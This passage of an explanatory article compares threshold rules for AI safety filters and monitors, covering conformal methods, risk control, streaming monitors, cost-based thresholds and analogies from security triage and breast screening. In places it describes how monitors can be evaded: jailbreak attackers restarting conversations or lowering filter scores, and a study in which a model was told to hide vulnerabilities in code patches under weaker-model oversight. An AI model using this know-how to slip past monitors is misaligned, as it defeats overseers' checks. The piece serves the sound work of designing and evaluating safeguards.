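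Most of these methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new exchange are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from the same traffic are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed archive. Calibration examples from last year are not exchangeable with today's traffic if users have since changed what they ask.

### Ranking a new exchange among benign ones

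Suppose an operator has n benign calibration exchanges. The conformal p-value of a new exchange with score s is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

If the new exchange is benign too, it is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so the chance that p is at most α is no more than α. An operator who flags exchanges with p ≤ 0.1% therefore gets an average false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. This rule is a frozen threshold chosen for an error-rate target. With 9,999 benign examples, it flags an exchange if no more than nine of them score as high or higher.

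A p-value of 0.1% doesn't mean that an exchange is 99.9% likely to be harmful. In the running example, an exchange with a score of 3.09 has a p-value of about 0.1%, but it is still 89% likely to be benign because harm is so rare.

With n benign calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm cap of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples, a third of what the umbrella algorithm needs. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest benign score in the sample. The true false-alarm rate then averages 0.1% over many calibration sets, but any one operator's rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) notes that the guarantee describes how the method works across researchers with different data, which may not satisfy any one of them.

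The shared calibration set also makes the p-values depend on one another. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine a batch of p-values and test whether the batch contains any harm, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is large and three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 20.5% of the time. They also construct stricter p-values that, with a chosen level of confidence, are valid for the particular calibration set used.

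### Capping the average loss

Conformal risk control extends the idea from false alarms to any loss that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, tell the operator to choose the least intrusive threshold for which

(n × observed risk + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the observed risk is the average loss on n calibration examples and B is the largest loss one example can cause. For a cap on the miss rate, the examples are all harmful, a miss costs 1 and a catch costs 0. B is then 1, and the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

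With a 5% target and 1,000 harmful examples, the filter may miss at most 49, because 50/1,001 is just under 5%. With 52 examples, the number in Anthropic's launch test of auto mode, it may miss at most one.

Adding B amounts to assuming that the next exchange will have the largest possible loss. If the operator could include that exchange in the sample, they could choose a threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 exchanges at or below α. By exchangeability, the new exchange is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss would also be at most α. The operator can't see its loss in advance, but assuming the worst always gives a threshold at least as strict, so the bound still holds.

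If no scores tie, the rule's average miss rate is at most 1/(n + 1) below the target α, so with a 5% target and 1,000 examples it lies between 4.9% and 5%. But the miss rate for a single calibration set can be well above or below the average. The table compares this average guarantee with the high-probability kind for a 5% target.

| Harmful examples | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Misses allowed, 95% confidence |
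|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | Too few examples |
| 52 | 1 | 26% | Too few examples |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 48% | 38 |

With 1,000 examples, the high-probability guarantee would typically produce about 21,000 more false alarms a day in the running example than the average guarantee, but it would cut the chance of exceeding the target from about 50% to 5%. An operator who calibrates a single filter for dangerous requests should probably accept the extra false alarms. The average guarantee makes more sense for an operator who recalibrates often and cares about the total over many calibrations.

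Under either kind of guarantee, a strict target means flagging many benign exchanges. In the running example, a miss rate of 1% means flagging 25% of them, and a miss rate of 0.1% means flagging 54%. If there are too few harmful examples to satisfy the condition, the rule uses the strictest setting and flags everything.

Losses can also be graded. An operator could count a missed weapons request as 1 and a missed minor violation as 0.1, then cap the average. But the method fails for losses that can rise as the filter becomes stricter, such as the share of flags that are false. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, which works well only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control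 for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that adding one example hardly changes the result, and that monotone losses are just one case where this holds.

The denominator of the error rate matters as much as α. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, use risk control for a gate that decides whether to release a language model's answers. The gate needs labels only during calibration, and it caps the share of all answers that are both released and wrong. Harm is so rare in the running example that a system with no filter would meet a 1% target defined this way.

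### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

A filter that monitors an answer as a model writes it checks the answer many times, and each check could raise a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, address this by treating the whole answer as one calibration example. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates how likely the answer is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold by risk control, with a guarantee that holds on average in one version and with high probability in another.

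They compared this with e-valuator, a sequential test that uses the whole history of scores. At each step, it estimates how much more likely that history would be for an unsafe answer than for a safe one. For a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm when this estimated ratio reaches 20, because the true ratio has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 when the answer is safe. A second version sets the cut-off from data instead.

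In the mathematics test, "unsafe" meant that the final answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Of the other two tests, one used conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model, and the other used FineHarm, a set of single-turn exchanges. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the study, gives these approximate results for the average guarantee at a false-alarm target of 20%.

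| Test | Unsafe outputs caught, single threshold | Caught, e-valuator | Share of output before the alarm, single threshold | Share before the alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The false-alarm rates stayed within their targets, except that one version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. This may be because e-valuator has to estimate the ratio from data.

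The single threshold had shorter average delays, but these cover only the outputs that each monitor caught. On the red-teaming conversations, it caught far fewer than e-valuator, which may have been slower on average because it also caught harm that emerged late. The verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. FineHarm had a verifier trained for that task, while the red-teaming test used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no extra computation, the catch rate at a false-alarm rate near 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

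A 20% target is also very loose for a safety filter. At that target, about 92% of alarms would be correct with Mistral, because most of its solutions are wrong, but only about 29% would be correct with Claude Haiku 4.5. A monitor that ranks cases well can still be hard to use at stricter targets. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work on four agent benchmarks in which such monitors did not always give useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

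Risk control can cap misses in the same setting. Schirmer and colleagues did this for the mathematics test, and the miss rate stayed at its target, though low targets caused many false alarms. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, cap the share of jailbreak conversations in which the user sees an unsafe reply. They calibrate on malicious conversations labelled with the turn at which the model first produces an unsafe reply, so an alarm that comes too late counts as a miss.

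*Conf-Guard* requires conversations to be exchangeable, but not the turns within them. An attacker may change tactics after every reply, as long as the attackers used for calibration are selected in the same way as those who appear later. The paper suggests hiring red-teamers at random from a pool. That would make the guarantee valid for attacks from the same pool, but real attackers select themselves. The cap also applies to each conversation, not to each attacker, and an attacker can keep starting new conversations.

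### When a target is out of reach

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines which targets a filter can meet. The study covers tasks with checkable answers, such as extracting names from text, filling in JSON fields and answering factual questions. The filter withholds outputs with low confidence scores, and it is certified if, with 90% confidence, the error rate among the released outputs is at most α.

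The model's own error rate, μ, sets a floor on how much the filter must withhold. The best possible filter withholds only wrong outputs. If it releases a share p of outputs, of which at most α are wrong, then μ can be at most αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% on one name-extraction test had to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% error target. A 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% had to withhold at least 35.6%. Better calibration can't lower these minimums, and real filters withhold more because their scores are imperfect.

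The same formula gives the minimum share of a coding agent's actions that a filter must block to meet a strict target. In Ji and colleagues' permission benchmark, 142 of 253 actions that changed something were unsafe. To keep unsafe actions below 10% of those allowed, even a perfect filter would have to block 51% of the 253. For a chatbot with one harmful exchange in 1,000, a filter could meet any target above 0.1% without blocking anything.

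Kotte tested 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target between 5% and 20%. The share certified depended on how the study bounded the true error rate:

- Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the average loss and the number of examples, certified 51 (7.1%).
- Bernstein's inequality, which also uses how much the losses vary, certified 72 (10.1%).
- A betting method certified 80 (11.2%). It simulates a gambler who bets that errors are rarer than the target, and issues a certificate once the gambler's money has grown tenfold.

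None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data. But 72 of the betting method's 80 certificates went to the 88 configurations whose losses varied least, which were probably mostly JSON tasks, where models already made few errors. With the target relaxed to 30%, the best method certified 16% of the name-extraction configurations and 8% of the question-answering ones.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

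Conformal decision theory drops exchangeability altogether. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the rule after every decision, once the loss is known. For a filter with threshold t, the update is

new t = t + η(α − loss),

where η is the step size. With η at 0.1 and a miss-rate target of 5%, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.095 and a catch raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one harmful exchange in 20 gets through.

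Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

average loss = α + (first t − last t)/(ηT).

The average loss can far exceed α only if the threshold has fallen a long way. The threshold can't keep falling if some threshold is strict enough to bring losses under control within a fixed number K of rounds. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe". The excess is then at most (D/η + K)/T, where D is the distance from the starting threshold to the safe one. This bound requires no assumptions about the traffic, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every exchange.

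The bound takes time to become useful. If the safe threshold is 3 units below the starting one and takes effect at once, the bound allows an average miss rate of up to 8.1% after 1,000 harmful exchanges and 5.3% after 10,000. It also limits only the average miss rate. In one simulation, a robot moving among pedestrians collided with them when the step size was too small for it to adapt in time.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used this update to control an AI agent. Several weaker models score each action the agent proposes, along with a safe default. The system adds up how far each action's scores differ from the default's, multiplies the total by a caution level λ, and subtracts the result from the action's usefulness. It then picks the action with the highest remainder. The update raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless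 one.

They tested the system on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, they told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch was always safe and served as the default. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch ten times. Without oversight, the system would have accepted a vulnerable patch for 55% of issues and solved 29%. Always choosing the default would have solved 12% and accepted no vulnerable patches. The last column below, calculated from these two baselines, shows how many issues a system would solve on average if it ignored the scores and picked at random between the most and least thorough patches, accepting vulnerable patches at the same rate.

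| Target | Vulnerable patches accepted | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but it solved at most four more issues out of 300 than the random mix would have. Hitting the target is therefore poor evidence that the weaker models could spot vulnerabilities. The update makes the system more cautious until it meets the target, however bad the scores are, so poor scores make the system less useful rather than making it miss the target. The results were better on a text adventure game with ethical choices, where setting a 15% target reduced avoidable violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

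The main difficulty in deployment is getting accurate feedback promptly. In the software test, the system learned after each issue whether the patch it had accepted was vulnerable. Overman and Bayati show that random feedback errors add a term to the bound that shrinks with more rounds, and that a delay of up to D rounds loosens the bound over T rounds by D/T. If an operator learned of every miss a day late, the bound after ten days would be ten percentage points looser. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it reacts only after a loss.

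To learn about an ordinary filter's misses, reviewers have to read large samples of the exchanges it passed. False alarms are much easier to study because they occur only among flagged exchanges. If reviewers already read every flagged exchange, an operator could use their verdicts to hold false alarms to a set share of traffic.

### Updating without labels

If nobody labels anything, the operator can still run the update on the flag rate:

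new t = t + η(flag − α),

where flag is 1 if the filter flagged the exchange and 0 if it didn't. Each flag raises the threshold and each pass lowers it slightly, so the long-run share of flags settles at α. This is a moving threshold that enforces a quota. Papers often call the result a false-alarm guarantee, which is accurate only when nearly all the traffic is benign.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calls the guarantee an accounting identity because it follows from the threshold update alone and holds whether or not the filter detects anything. The number of flags above the quota over any period equals the change in the threshold divided by η. In the tenfold surge, the moving threshold rises from 3.09 to 4.06, which at η = 0.01 means about 97 extra flags in total. The flag rate then returns to normal while the filter misses 86% of the harm. A frozen threshold would have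 produced about 4,200 extra flags every day.

Slow changes are even harder to notice. If scores rise by c per exchange, the flag rate exceeds the quota by c/η for as long as the rise continues, no matter how far the scores have moved in total. Atarmla also proves a limit on every detection rule. If a monitor must tolerate harmless drift in either direction at up to a certain speed, it can't reliably detect harmful drift of up to twice that speed, because a harmful rise on top of a harmless fall can look exactly like a harmless rise.

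An operator who uses this update should log the threshold as well as the flag rate, because a rising threshold shows that something has changed even when the flag rate stays on target.

### Controlling precision

A cap on the false-alarm rate doesn't limit the share of flags that are false. Jin and Candès (2022) show this in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* with a search for HIV drugs in which only 3% of the candidate molecules were active. They used ordinary conformal prediction, which gives each molecule a set of possible labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. At a rate of 90%, about 80% of the molecules labelled only "active" were inactive, and at 99%, more than 35% were.

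Their method, conformal selection, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flags. To keep it at or below q for a batch of m exchanges, the operator does the following:

1. Calculate a conformal p-value for each exchange and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Flag the k exchanges with the smallest p-values.

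If k exchanges have p-values of at most qk/m, we expect no more than about m × qk/m = qk of them to be benign, or a share q of the flags. The cut-off rises with k, so the rule is more lenient when more exchanges in a batch show strong evidence of harm.

Setting q to 50% gives roughly the earlier thresholds that kept half the flags correct in the running example. The table also shows the number of flags and the tenfold surge.

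| Harmful exchanges a day | Threshold | Flags | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.25 | 21 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3.39 | 700 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 2.45 | 14,200 | 71% |

When harm surges, a quota raises the threshold, an error-rate target leaves it unchanged, and a precision target lowers it. Lowering the threshold would suit an operator who can call in more reviewers, because each additional flag remains worth reading. But it would overwhelm a fixed staff, since the number of flags grows twentyfold when harm grows tenfold.

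Strict precision targets require a lot of calibration data. With q at 10% and 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, the filter would flag about 125, and the cut-off for p would be about 0.00125%. A p-value that small requires at least 80,000 calibration examples. The guarantee is also an average over batches, and a batch with no flags counts as having no false flags. A filter that flagged nothing on nine days out of ten, and only harmless exchanges on the tenth, would have a false discovery rate of 10%.

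Conformal selection can't choose k until it has the whole batch, so it can't be used for blocking in real time. *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications* (2025) describes a streaming version that sets each new cut-off based on past flags. This version controls a running average of the false discovery rate in which older decisions count for less.

### New traffic, attackers and subgroups

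To test what happens when exchangeability fails, Kotte calibrated a filter on one dataset and used it on another, with a 10% target for errors among released outputs. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Online updates at seven step sizes did no better, because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new items and the update counted a withheld output as a loss of zero. By that measure, a system that withholds 80% of its outputs and gets half the rest wrong has an average loss of 10%. Updates did help with gradual change, cutting the share of violations from 15 in 25 to 1 in 25 when the study split datasets by their original order.

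A stricter monitor, which releases nothing until it has enough evidence that the target holds, had no violations in the same 16 transfers. On data where the target was attainable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. But it needs the correct answers for withheld outputs as well as released ones. Kotte proves that without the answers for withheld outputs, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target under arbitrary change.

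Another repair gives more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble current traffic. This works when the mix of inputs changes but each kind of input remains as risky as before. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that reweighting can't fix, in which social pressure changes a language model's behaviour but not the inputs used for weighting. Every calibration example then gets a weight of 1, so reweighting has no effect. Reweighting by topic could fail in the same way if a jailbreak lowered a filter's score without changing the topic of the request.

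Even when traffic doesn't change, a filter can meet an average guarantee and still work badly for one group. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a system that suppresses hospital alarms it classifies as false, with a risk target of 5%. The measured risk was 2.9% when the patient's data were complete and 7.5% when no usable pulse signal was available, though the second figure comes from only 16 errors in 213 cases. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), conformal predictions with a 90% target contained the right answer for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 or over, who were at the highest risk.

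Calibrating each group separately fixes this for the groups the operator has thought of, but it can require far more interventions. In the cardiovascular study, it brought the oldest group up to 90% but also raised the share of that group referred to a clinician from 59% to 71%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that a single threshold exceeded its risk target in 31% to 39% of trials when the questions became harder, while separate thresholds stayed at or near the target. In a related comparison, separate thresholds reduced the share of questions the system answered from 85% to 48%.

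## Can costs decide, and can the rules be combined?

Neyman-Pearson and conformal methods can hold an error rate near a target, but the operator still has to choose the target. One way to choose it is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let c_f be the cost of a false alarm and c_m the cost of a miss, and suppose an exchange has probability p of being harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − p)c_f on average, and passing it costs p × c_m. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)c_f < p × c_m, which rearranges to

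p > c_f/(c_f + c_m).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best decision may therefore be to act as if the less likely outcome were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

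Costs can also differ from item to item. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment of x dollars, it loses x if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. An AI filter could likewise use a lower cut-off for weapons than for minor violations.

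### The costs each rule implies

An operator can also work backwards from a threshold to the costs that would justify it. In the running example, the odds that an exchange with score s is harmful are π/(1 − π) × L(s), where L(s) is the likelihood ratio, exp(3s − 4.5). At the best threshold t, these odds equal c_f/c_m, so

c_m/c_f = (1 − π)/(π × L(t)).

At the threshold of 3.09, L is about 118. With one harmful exchange in 1,000, the ratio is 999/118, or about 8.5, so the threshold makes sense if a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. After a tenfold rise in harm, the frozen threshold implies a ratio of 99/118, or about 0.84. The moving threshold rises to 4.063, where L is about 2,180, and implies a ratio of 99/2,180, or about 0.045. The table also includes two rules from earlier.

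| Rule | Ratio with 100 harmful exchanges a day | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold of 3.09 | 85 | 8.5 | 0.84 |
| Quota of 1,463 flags | 115 | 8.5 | 0.045 |
| Miss rate of 10% | 5,190 | 519 | 51 |
| Precision of 50% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

In the surge, the frozen threshold lets through an exchange that scores just under 3.09, even though it is 54% likely to be harmful. The quota lets through exchanges that are 96% likely to be harmful. Nobody would choose either cut-off by weighing the costs. Of these quantities, only precision keeps the implied ratio roughly steady when held fixed, though even then the ratio doubles.

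If an operator instead kept the ratio at 8.5, the threshold would fall to 2.32 in the surge. The filter would catch 75% of the harm and raise about 17,600 flags a day. At that ratio, the total cost of errors would be about 1.5 times as high with the frozen threshold, and 2.3 times as high with the quota, as with the cost-based threshold. If harm instead became ten times rarer, the cost-based threshold would rise to 3.86, and the filter would raise about 77 flags a day and catch 20% of the harm. To follow this rule, an operator needs to know that prevalence has changed.

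### Disputed costs and unreliable probabilities

Feng and colleagues object that assigning these costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and that experts can't easily supply them in most applications. They mention setting the cost ratio to the ratio of benign to harmful items as a way around this. In the running example, a miss would then count 999 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold would be 1.5 and the filter would raise about 67,000 false alarms a day, so the choice is hardly neutral. It also lowers the cost assigned to each miss as harm becomes more common, so the threshold never moves, as with the weights that Google DeepMind put on error rates.

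Every threshold implies a cost, even if the operator refuses to name one. But the operator doesn't need an exact figure. Provost and Fawcett suggest working with a range, and give an example in which a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250, so a miss costs 10 to 25 times as much as a false alarm. In the running example, raising that ratio from 10 to 25 lowers the threshold from 3.03 to 2.73 and raises the catch rate from 49% to 61%. People who disagree about the costs may disagree much less about the threshold.

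Catastrophic misses are harder to put a cost on. If a miss were as bad as a million false alarms, the threshold would be −0.80 and the filter would flag 79% of benign exchanges. Few companies would run such a service. Most misses don't lead to a catastrophe, though. If one missed request in a million led to a disaster costing $10 billion, the average miss would cost $10,000. But the one-in-a-million rate would be a guess, and starting from a threshold of 3.09, an estimate ten times higher would produce roughly ten times as many false alarms. For harms this serious, it seems more honest to cap the miss rate directly and admit that the cap is a judgement.

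The cost rule also needs real probabilities, and many filters don't provide them. If an operator trained the running example's filter on equal numbers of benign and harmful exchanges, it would put the probability of harm at a score of 3.09 at 99.2%. In traffic with one harmful exchange in 1,000, the true figure is 10.5%. An operator who didn't correct for this and flagged everything above 10.5% would flag more than a fifth of all benign exchanges. Elkan gives the correction, which amounts to multiplying the odds by

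[π_new/(1 − π_new)] / [π_old/(1 − π_old)].

Here the odds of 118 become 118/999, which is a probability of 10.5%. The correction works only if the scores within each class are distributed as they were in training.

Some filters have problems that this correction can't fix. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language-model moderators' confidence with how often they were right. The average gap ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gap was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on benign ones, many of which it wrongly flagged. OLMo had the highest miss rate despite having the smallest gap. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest classifiers it tested, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable probabilities than its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Even LLaDA-Guard had an average gap of 0.0875, almost as large as the 10.5% cut-off.

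However, the operator only needs to know how often exchanges near the threshold are harmful. If reviewers labelled 400 exchanges with scores close to 3.09 and found 42 harmful ones, the implied cost ratio would be between about 6 and 12. The operator could then move the threshold and repeat the check, without relying on the filter's own probabilities.

### What another reviewer is worth

When people review the flags, the cost of a false alarm is mostly the time it takes to read it, but a correct flag takes time too. Elkan criticises a well-known set of loan data for a similar mistake in its costs. It assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. If every review costs k and every miss costs M, reviewing an exchange is worthwhile when

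p > k/M.

An operator who can't settle on a value for M can treat review capacity as fixed and have reviewers work down the ranked list. If the next exchange on the list has probability p of being harmful, one more review is worth p × M. Economists call this value a shadow price. It rises when harmful exchanges become more common, even if the staff and the quota stay the same.

The table applies this to a quota of 1,463 reviews a day. One additional reviewer reads 36 exchanges a day, recognises every harmful one and, in this illustration, costs $300 a day.

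| Harmful exchanges a day | Chance that the next exchange in line is harmful | Harmful exchanges another reviewer would find each day | Cost of a miss at which hiring breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.3 | about $970 |
| 1,000 | 10.5% | 3.8 | $79 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 34 | $9 |

A manager who can't say exactly what a miss costs may still be sure that it is more than $9. The implied ratio of 0.045 in the surge therefore means that the company is badly short of reviewers, not that it considers misses cheap. If it can't hire more reviewers, the same figures can support restricting the service until the surge passes.

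### What combined rules leave exposed

An operator can use one rule to cover some of another's weaknesses. These are four common combinations or additions:

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose first stage, strict second stage | Misses at the first stage and wrongful interventions at the second | Harm that the second stage clears, and computing costs if escalations surge |
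| False-alarm target, with an alarm when flags exceed capacity | The false-alarm rate, and the time an overload goes unnoticed | Harm that scores like benign traffic, and the backlog until help arrives |
| Quota, with random checks of unflagged exchanges | Workload | Misses in a surge, at least until the checks reveal them |
| Precision floor | The share of reviews spent on false alarms | Misses when harm is rare, and workload when it is common |

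Suppose reviewers can handle 1,700 flags a day and the threshold stays at 3.09. The capacity alarm would go off when harmful exchanges rose from 1,000 to about 1,500 a day. The reviewers could then read the 1,700 highest-scoring flags, which is a quota, while the operator looked for more staff. But if attackers made harmful exchanges score like benign ones, 9,000 of them would produce about nine flags, too few to set off the alarm.

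Random checks can detect that kind of attack, though slowly. If reviewers with a quota of 1,463 spent 100 of their reviews on random unflagged exchanges, they would give up about 11 catches a day. They would normally find one miss every 19 days, but in the tenfold surge they would find about six a week, so the operator would probably notice within days. Somebody would still have to act on the results. U.S. Bank stopped sampling after its samples showed that its limits were too tight.

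A precision floor works well with a quota in some conditions. With a floor of 50%, reviewers would get about 700 flags on a normal day, so more than half of their 1,463 reviews would be free for other checks. In the surge, the quota would keep the number of flags below the 14,200 that the precision floor alone would produce. But neither rule limits misses, and a filter could satisfy both by flagging only the most obvious cases.

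### Security alerts that a second stage discards

A strict second stage can look excellent if the operator counts only false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and used language models to decide which security alerts should reach analysts. In one test, 73 attacks took place over a day and a half. The first stage detected 39 of them and raised 49 false alarms. The last column, calculated from Canale's results, shows how many false alarms each pipeline removed for every detected attack it discarded.

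| Second stage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks discarded | False alarms removed per attack discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 2.6 |
| The same model, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 4 with investigation tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 9 of 39 | 5.1 |

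Adding Flash-Lite without limits makes sense only if missing an attack is less harmful than reading 2.6 false alarms. Few security teams would accept that trade. The limits let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the first stage's risk score was below 0.9. With them, the system missed six fewer attacks and left analysts seven more false alarms to read, which looks like a good trade. But if analysts couldn't read the full queue, they would have missed some of the 39 attacks anyway. A fairer test for a team with fixed capacity would compare the language model with cutting the queue by risk score alone.

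Canale then built a complete pipeline with a better first stage and stronger protection against wrongful closures. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks bypassed the second-stage model this way, so it could not discard them. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and discarded none of the other 25 attacks. A small local model reduced false alarms to 2.2 a day but discarded 15 of the 25. In three new simulations, Gemini 4 discarded 4 of 23. Because the first stage had also improved, these results don't show how much the bypass alone helped. They do support judging a second stage by the attacks it discards and limiting in advance which alerts it can close.

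A better investigation can reduce misses without adding many false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system called AIDA on 1,247 security alerts. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks, while the earlier approach with the best F1 score missed 40.4%. The share of alerts that analysts had to investigate rose to 18.4%, but about 95% of those alerts were real attacks. That percentage was so high partly because about 18% of all the alerts in the test were attacks, and it would be far lower where attacks are rare.

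### Breast screening with limits on both sides

England's breast-screening programme limits interventions and misses together. Radiologists examine X-rays and recall some women for further tests, so "recall" here means an intervention, not the catch rate. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, in force since 2021, set these minimum acceptable levels for each local service:

| Measure | First screen | Later screens |
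|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | Below 9% | Below 4% |
| Recalled women who have cancer (precision) | At least 8% | At least 24% |
| Invasive cancers found, divided by the number expected | At least 1.00 | At least 1.00 |

Another standard limits the rate of invasive cancers that appear between screens, known as interval cancers. Services should have fewer than 0.65 per 1,000 women screened in the first year after a screen, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third. *Breast screening supporting information*, updated in January 2026, advises officials to read several of the standards together. It warns that very high precision may mean a service is recalling only women with obvious cancers and missing smaller ones.

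The programme based its limits on recall and precision on the range of results services achieved between 2016 and 2019, not on an estimate of costs. The expected number of cancers comes from a Swedish trial, adjusted for women's ages and for a later rise in the disease. This number and interval cancers give the programme two outside checks on misses. Operators of AI filters usually have neither, so they could easily copy the recall limit and the precision floor but would need large random samples to check for misses.

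English data suggest that both very low and very high recall rates are poor choices. *An analysis of 11.3 million screening tests* (Blanks, Wallis and colleagues, 2018) compared 80 screening units, with additional Dutch data. Its models showed detection falling more and more steeply as recall dropped below 4.6% at first screens or 2.6% at later ones. Above 7% at first screens and 4% at later ones, services find very few additional cancers, and those are mainly low- and intermediate-grade cancers that haven't spread out of the milk ducts, according to *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade*. A separate study of 5.1 million UK screens linked lower recall rates to more interval cancers (Radiological Society of North America, *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers*, 2018). These studies compare services that may also differ in their patients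 and radiologists, so they can't prove what would happen if one service changed its rate.

The Netherlands has traditionally recalled far fewer women. After a 2005 simulation study, radiologists there were advised to raise their recall rate from 1% to about 2%. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026), van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues examined whether a further change would help. They asked 21 radiologists, during their normal work, to score how suspicious each X-ray looked. The radiologists recommended recall in 2.26% of 40,829 readings. The team used the scores to predict what would happen at other thresholds. The last column is calculated from these predictions.

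| Change in the share of readings flagged | Change in cancers detected per 1,000 readings | False alarms per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Down 1 percentage point | −0.65 | 14 avoided for each cancer lost |
| Down 0.5 points | −0.27 | 18 avoided for each cancer lost |
| Up 0.5 points | +0.14 | 35 added for each cancer gained |
| Up 1 point | +0.29 | 33 added for each cancer gained |

The current rate therefore makes sense if missing a cancer is as bad as about 18 to 35 false alarms. Van der Waal and colleagues call it close to optimal because detection starts to level off there. But someone who thought a missed cancer was as bad as 50 false alarms would want a higher rate. The curve can show how many false alarms to expect at each rate, but the right choice also depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. The predictions are also for single readings, while the Dutch programme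 has two radiologists read every X-ray.

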